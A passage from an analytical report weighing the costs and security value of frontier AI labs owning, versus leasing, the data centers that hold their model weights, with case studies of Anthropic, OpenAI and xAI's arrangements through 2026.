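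Over six years, the staff and repairs add about $1 billion, bringing the total premium to $4.5 billion. By comparison, serving models with attestation reduces throughput by 1.5–3% when the software is well configured, which costs roughly $130 million to $255 million a year on a site of this size. Where attestation works, it is a much cheaper way than ownership to stop individual administrators from reading the weights.

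Lost flexibility could cost more than any of these and is the hardest to price. A site on the SL5 draft's isolated network can't serve outside customers directly, so a lab with more research capacity than it needed couldn't simply sell the surplus. Ownership also makes it harder to change plans. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene and moved the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. If OpenAI had owned the land and half-finished buildings, it would have had to find a buyer or tenant itself.

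### A six-month delay at a one-gigawatt site

Suppose a lab has to wait six months longer for a gigawatt of computing if it builds its own secure site than if it rents. Scaling up the Louisiana figures, the lab loses $32 billion in revenue and saves $5 billion in chip rent while it waits, for a net loss of $27 billion. If the chips arrive on time and sit in a warehouse, the lab doesn't save the $5 billion, and its loss is the full $32 billion.

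| What the lab would have done with the computing | Cost of the delay | Multiple of the $4.5 billion premium |
|---|---|---|
| Served customers with all of it | $27 billion | 6 |
| Served customers with a third of it | $5.7 billion | 1.3 |
| Rents a substitute at Nscale's price and loses no sales | $3.9 billion | 0.9 |

The size of the security premium barely matters in the first row. Doubling the cost of secure construction would raise the premium to $8 billion, still less than a third of the loss from the delay. The answer depends on how much of the missing computing would have earned money immediately, and whether the lab can get it elsewhere. The delay costs more than the premium if the computing would have earned at least 30% of the Louisiana estimate. Anthropic's company-wide revenue per gigawatt is close to that threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about which cost is larger.

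Renting a substitute has an obvious drawback, because the weights then spend six months on the machines the lab was trying to leave.

In the earlier comparison of attestation and ownership, which used invented inputs, the yearly chance of a breach with attestation was 1.5% on a rented site and 0.5% on the lab's own. Spread over six years, the $4.5 billion premium for ownership is worth paying for that one-percentage-point reduction only if a leak would cost at least $75 billion. Adding the $27 billion cost of delay raises the threshold to about $520 billion. The $6.8 billion in lost sales from the earlier example of a leak is far below both thresholds, so the case for paying has to rest on the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

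A lab can avoid most of this cost by securing only part of the site. If it opened nine-tenths of the site on schedule as an ordinary data center and held back one-tenth for its most sensitive work, a six-month delay to that tenth would cost at most $2.7 billion. The secure tenth would still have 100 megawatts, as much as four of the small sites that labs are now trying to rent.

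## What frontier labs chose between 2024 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the largest labs that aren't subsidiaries of a cloud company, have mostly chosen data centers that other companies own and run. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, built its own data center and then began renting it to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's rented clusters

Anthropic first relied on Amazon and Google. In October 2025, AWS opened Project Rainier, a cluster it built for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon owns the chips and the main campus in Indiana, and AWS runs the machines. The same month, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's accelerators (TPUs).

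Both arrangements have since grown. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic committed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Upstox lists another five gigawatts from Google and the chip company Broadcom, and $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also turned to much smaller operators. Nscale will host it at the Monarch Compute Campus, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) summarises a report about a 350-megawatt site in Texas, where Hut 8 is developing the data center and the neocloud Lambda will install the chips. Anthropic also signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud company that had launched only a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic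 signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. The argument that an established operator will protect the weights better than a beginner hardly applies to Volta.

### From Fluidstack to Anthropic Direct

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. The companies said the sites would be custom-built for Anthropic. Fluidstack (2025) said the 800 permanent jobs would pay an average of nearly $144,000 a year, which suggests that many are for engineers and skilled technicians. The companies did not say in either announcement who would employ the permanent staff.

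Anthropic then began dealing directly with landlords. In July 2026 it leased TeraWulf's campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for $19 billion over 20 years, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that it is in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity from a developer that the investment firm Apollo controls.

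Theseus Infrastructure, which will be Anthropic's landlord and site operator, followed in August. It is owned by funds managed by Macquarie and by GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. The two investors promised only "the majority of the equity" for each project and did not say who would supply the rest, so the headline *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) is only nearly right. The investors also called Anthropic the "anchor tenant", so there may be other tenants.

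Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, calls the newer approach "Anthropic Direct". The company leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The first such facility opened in 2026. The filing lists a Fluidstack subsidiary as a provider of "data center development and operations services".

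Anthropic will lease its planned data centers and another company will operate them, although some press reports gave a different impression. In June, The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic planned to "lease and manage its own data centers". Fortune's headline in October said Anthropic would set up its own, but the article, by Forlini, said partners would manage the sites on an ongoing basis.

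Anthropic Direct can still shrink the trusted computing base (TCB). A model that runs only at these sites no longer depends on the administrators of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It depends instead on Fluidstack or another operator, whose access is determined by what "operations services" include. If Fluidstack only maintains the building and swaps broken parts, its staff can't log in. If it also administers the servers, Anthropic has replaced one company that can read its weights with another, though Fluidstack doesn't sell a rival model.

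### What Anthropic bought and what it leased

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Even if all of it had gone to data centers, it would have paid for only about 12 megawatts at the earlier estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt. As of June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. It had also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's contract to buy electricity, slightly more than it spent on property and equipment in those six months.

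Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different contracts and dates, and because the company has amended its filing several times.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | June 30 | Leases signed but not begun |
| About $265.6 billion | June 30 | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments |
| $530 billion | October | Data center leasing deals, according to The Information |
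| $542–567 billion | October 26 filing | $417 billion of computing deals, plus TPU capacity for 2028–2031 |
| $895.4 billion | Early November amendment | Computing commitments |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

Global Data Center Hub warns against adding the filing's measures together, because they overlap. Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion of deals after 2025, although Forlini, who gives the fourth total, dates them to the end of that year. Global Data Center Hub's figures for that date come to only about $105 billion, even if none of them overlap. The last two totals come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). On any of these measures, Anthropic is renting hundreds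 of times more than it bought.

Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some power and data center contracts run for 20, so a landlord's right to enter the halls could outlast four generations of chips. Many of these sites will open in 2027 or 2028, so Anthropic may still be able to ask for shielded rooms at some of them. If it has already signed a lease that doesn't provide for them, it will have to negotiate for them, and the landlord can refuse.

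Anthropic may soon have enough money to build its own data centers. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to build roughly 1.5 gigawatts of capacity. The company says it expects more of its computing investment to take the form of capital spending and other commitments, but those commitments include leases.

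### OpenAI, from Microsoft to Stargate

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025, and owned and ran the machines that trained GPT-4. It then had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new capacity until October 2025. That month, Microsoft gave up that right and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS.

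Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so a private data center alone would not keep those models from Microsoft.

OpenAI's main alternative is Stargate, a programme it announced in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years. Under the announced terms, SoftBank had financial responsibility and OpenAI had "operational responsibility", which seems to mean that OpenAI would run the data centers.

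OpenAI rents computing from Oracle at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built the campus and owns the buildings together with outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings, supplies the NVIDIA chips and runs the machines as part of its cloud. Oracle is in the same position with the model weights OpenAI keeps there as Microsoft is with those in an Azure data center, except that Oracle doesn't develop its own frontier models.

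Other Stargate sites divide the work differently. Vantage Data Centers is building the campuses in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin, for Oracle to use on OpenAI's behalf. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI leases directly from SB Energy, a SoftBank company it chose in January 2026 to build and operate the site. OpenAI also invested $500 million in SB Energy for a small stake, which might help it negotiate over access but doesn't give its engineers credentials for the site's systems.

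OpenAI seems to be moving towards leases like the one in Milam County. 22V Research (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was renting "powered shells", buildings with electricity but no computers, and that OpenAI was pursuing similar strategies. But Milam County and Port Washington are not due to reach their planned capacity until late 2028, and Abilene, the first large Stargate site to open, runs on Oracle's cloud.

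### xAI, from owner to host

xAI began as a tenant too. It trained Grok 2 on about 24,000 NVIDIA chips that it rented from Oracle, and the two companies discussed a much bigger deal. In July 2024 Musk explained why xAI would build its next cluster itself. It had to be faster than any other AI company, he wrote, so it needed "our own hands on the steering wheel". The result was Colossus in Memphis, the clearest example of an independent lab that controlled its own frontier site.

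xAI was independent until February 2026, when it merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus 2, now belong to a parent company that also runs them, much as Google does for DeepMind. Even here, ownership is not quite complete. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a separate company would buy $20 billion worth of chips and equipment for Colossus 2 and rent it to xAI.

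By the spring, SpaceX had more computing capacity than its own lab, xAI, was using efficiently. Miami Herald (2026) cites an internal memo that put xAI's use of its chips at only 11%. That figure may be the share of the chips' peak speed that the software achieved, rather than the share of chips in use. If so, xAI's software was inefficient, since Meta reported 38–43% on that measure when it trained Llama 3, but the site was far from idle.

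In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, while xAI would stay on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But SpaceX stated in its prospectus that the agreement covered both sites, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and SpaceX could earn money from unused capacity.

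At the end of September, Anthropic's possible payments under the deal were $84.5 billion. By November, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), its filings gave a maximum of $120.5 billion, with all the computing due by December and a monthly cost of about $3.1 billion from then on. Three months at that rate would cost more than Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The payments may end much earlier than planned, since either company can cancel at short notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that SpaceX requested the short term.

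SpaceX also rents to Google and to Reflection AI, a smaller lab that will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX expects its AI infrastructure business to bring in $300 billion to $500 billion once ten gigawatts are running. If it does, Colossus will be more the start of a large cloud company than a private site.

SpaceX's new business affects the security of both labs. Anthropic now has an operator that develops a competing model and whose chief executive had publicly attacked Claude, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out. xAI has given up one advantage of a private site. If another lab's engineers have full control of rented servers at Colossus 2, SpaceX has to make sure they can't tamper with the firmware or reach xAI's part of the network.

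### Who does what at each site

The table summarises the main arrangements. Companies rarely announce who employs their technicians, so most of the last column is inferred from who operates the site.

| Site and user | Building | Chips | Operator | Technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana (Anthropic) | Amazon | Amazon | AWS | AWS or contractors |
| Hut 8 site, Texas (Anthropic) | Hut 8 | Lambda | Lambda runs the cloud service | Lambda, Hut 8 or contractors |
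| Anthropic Direct sites | Landlords and developers | Companies that lease them to Anthropic | Fluidstack or another partner | Partner or contractors |
| Hawesville, Kentucky (Anthropic) | TeraWulf | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Theseus sites (Anthropic) | Theseus | Unclear | Theseus, at least for the building | Unclear |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | Crusoe and investors | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle, Crusoe or contractors |
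| Milam County, Texas (OpenAI) | SB Energy | Unclear | SB Energy, at least for the building | Unclear |
| Colossus 1 and 2 (xAI, Anthropic and others) | SpaceX | SpaceX, partly through a leasing company | SpaceX | SpaceX or contractors |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to own or operate any site in the table. The unclear entries matter most for security, because a lab that leases an empty building might still run the machines itself.

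In the earlier toy comparison, each cloud company had a 1% chance a year of failing as a whole. With the three clouds Anthropic used at the end of 2025, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 3%. Adding SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, Volta and Fluidstack makes eight operators and raises the chance to 7.7%, if all of them hold readable copies of the same model. Anthropic can keep the chance lower by sending its best models to only a few of these companies. Forlini reports that Anthropic has software for deciding which work runs on which chips and clouds, though the software's stated purposes are to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier.

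### The reasons the labs give

Labs most often cite demand and supply to explain their choices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. When it signed with SpaceX, its co-founder Tom Brown wrote that keeping up with demand would mean moving "a lot of atoms", which he thought SpaceX did better than anyone.

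Cost is another reason. 22V Research puts the rent for a powered shell at about $2 million per megawatt a year, against about $16 million for complete service from Nscale or Lambda. The Kentucky lease fits this estimate, at $2.4 million. Anthropic still pays for chips, electricity and staff, but it avoids a cloud company's profit margin on them. Amodei has shown little interest in owning buildings for their own sake. He told Fortune (2026) that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center," in an interview the magazine first published in December 2025.

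Anthropic also wants to rely less on its competitors. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into its business and use that insight to compete with it. The second risk concerns the secrecy of Anthropic's plans and computing needs, not of its model weights. Its independence is only partial, however. According to Forlini, Google and Amazon are among the largest sources of potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure this year, at $20 billion and $15 billion.

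The table lists six occasions when the labs or their partners explained a major choice.

| Occasion | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| Musk on building Colossus, July 2024 | Speed |
| Stargate launch, January 2025 | American leadership, jobs, national security |
| Anthropic and Fluidstack, November 2025 | Efficiency, speed, customer demand |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, May 2026 | Supply for Anthropic, income for SpaceX |
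| Theseus, August 2026 | Customer demand |
| Anthropic Direct, October 2026 | Less reliance on competitors, lower cost, supply |

Security is among the stated reasons on only one of the six occasions, and there it means that Stargate would help protect the United States and its allies. Protecting model weights is not a stated reason on any of them. An outside analyst, Jack Gold, did expect projects like these to keep model development confidential.

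A company has little reason to discuss theft in a press release about jobs, so this omission is weak evidence of what its security staff think. The labs have discussed theft elsewhere. In May 2024, OpenAI published six measures for protecting advanced AI, including accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, stronger isolation between a cloud's customers, and better physical security in data centers. Anthropic and Pattern Labs pursued a similar idea in their paper on confidential inference. Both labs asked for technology that would let them trust a data center's operator less, but neither argued that a lab should become the operator.

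### Low value or scarce computing?

The labs may have made these choices because they think ownership would add little to their security. If most thieves get in through stolen passwords and careless employees, a private building is an expensive way to stop the rest. The two labs' interest in attestation fits this explanation, as does the report by Nanos and colleagues that frontier labs generally limit neocloud staff to read-only access. A lab that already holds the administrator credentials on rented machines has less to gain from buying the building.

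Attestation still slows training too much to be practical for the largest runs, so it can't fully explain the labs' choices. Labs that train on rented machines are accepting that the operators could read the weights, unless contracts keep the operators' staff away from the hosts.

The other explanation is that the labs would like more control but can't wait for it. Anthropic's third quarter supports this. Rijo reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. With more time, it probably would not have signed with a week-old supplier either, or discussed renting from Meta, another competitor, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes. These deals show what a lab will accept when customers are waiting, but they are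 weak evidence of how it would value a private site if computing were plentiful.

Scarcity explains less about the sites that open later. The first part of the Kentucky campus is due in the second half of 2027, at least a year after Anthropic signed the lease, which is long enough to hire and train some operators. At the Theseus sites, Anthropic agreed to an outside operator before the partners had found all the land. It may have wanted Macquarie's experience and money more than control of the staff, or it may plan to run the machines itself while Theseus runs the buildings.

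Scarcity also doesn't rule out a small secure site. At $41 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data center would cost about $4.1 billion, and if its building and plant cost 25% more, the total would still be less than $4.5 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on short-term computing in one quarter. The company may already be preparing such a site in a leased building without announcing it, since publicity would help an attacker. Its capital spending suggests only that it had not bought one by June.

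xAI is a useful comparison because it had both its own site and computing to spare. SpaceX could have kept other labs out of Colossus, but it chose the rent. Musk was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 partly because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, which may mean that he cared about separation or only that the machines were free. The later extension to Colossus 2 makes the second interpretation more likely.

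Scarcity therefore better explains most of the clouds Anthropic added in 2026. For the planned sites, the labs seem instead to see some security value in running a data center themselves but rank it below speed, cheaper capital and independence from competitors. That ranking reflects the harm the labs themselves would suffer if a model were stolen. Others would be harmed too, so the labs' choices are a poor guide to how much ownership is worth to everyone else.
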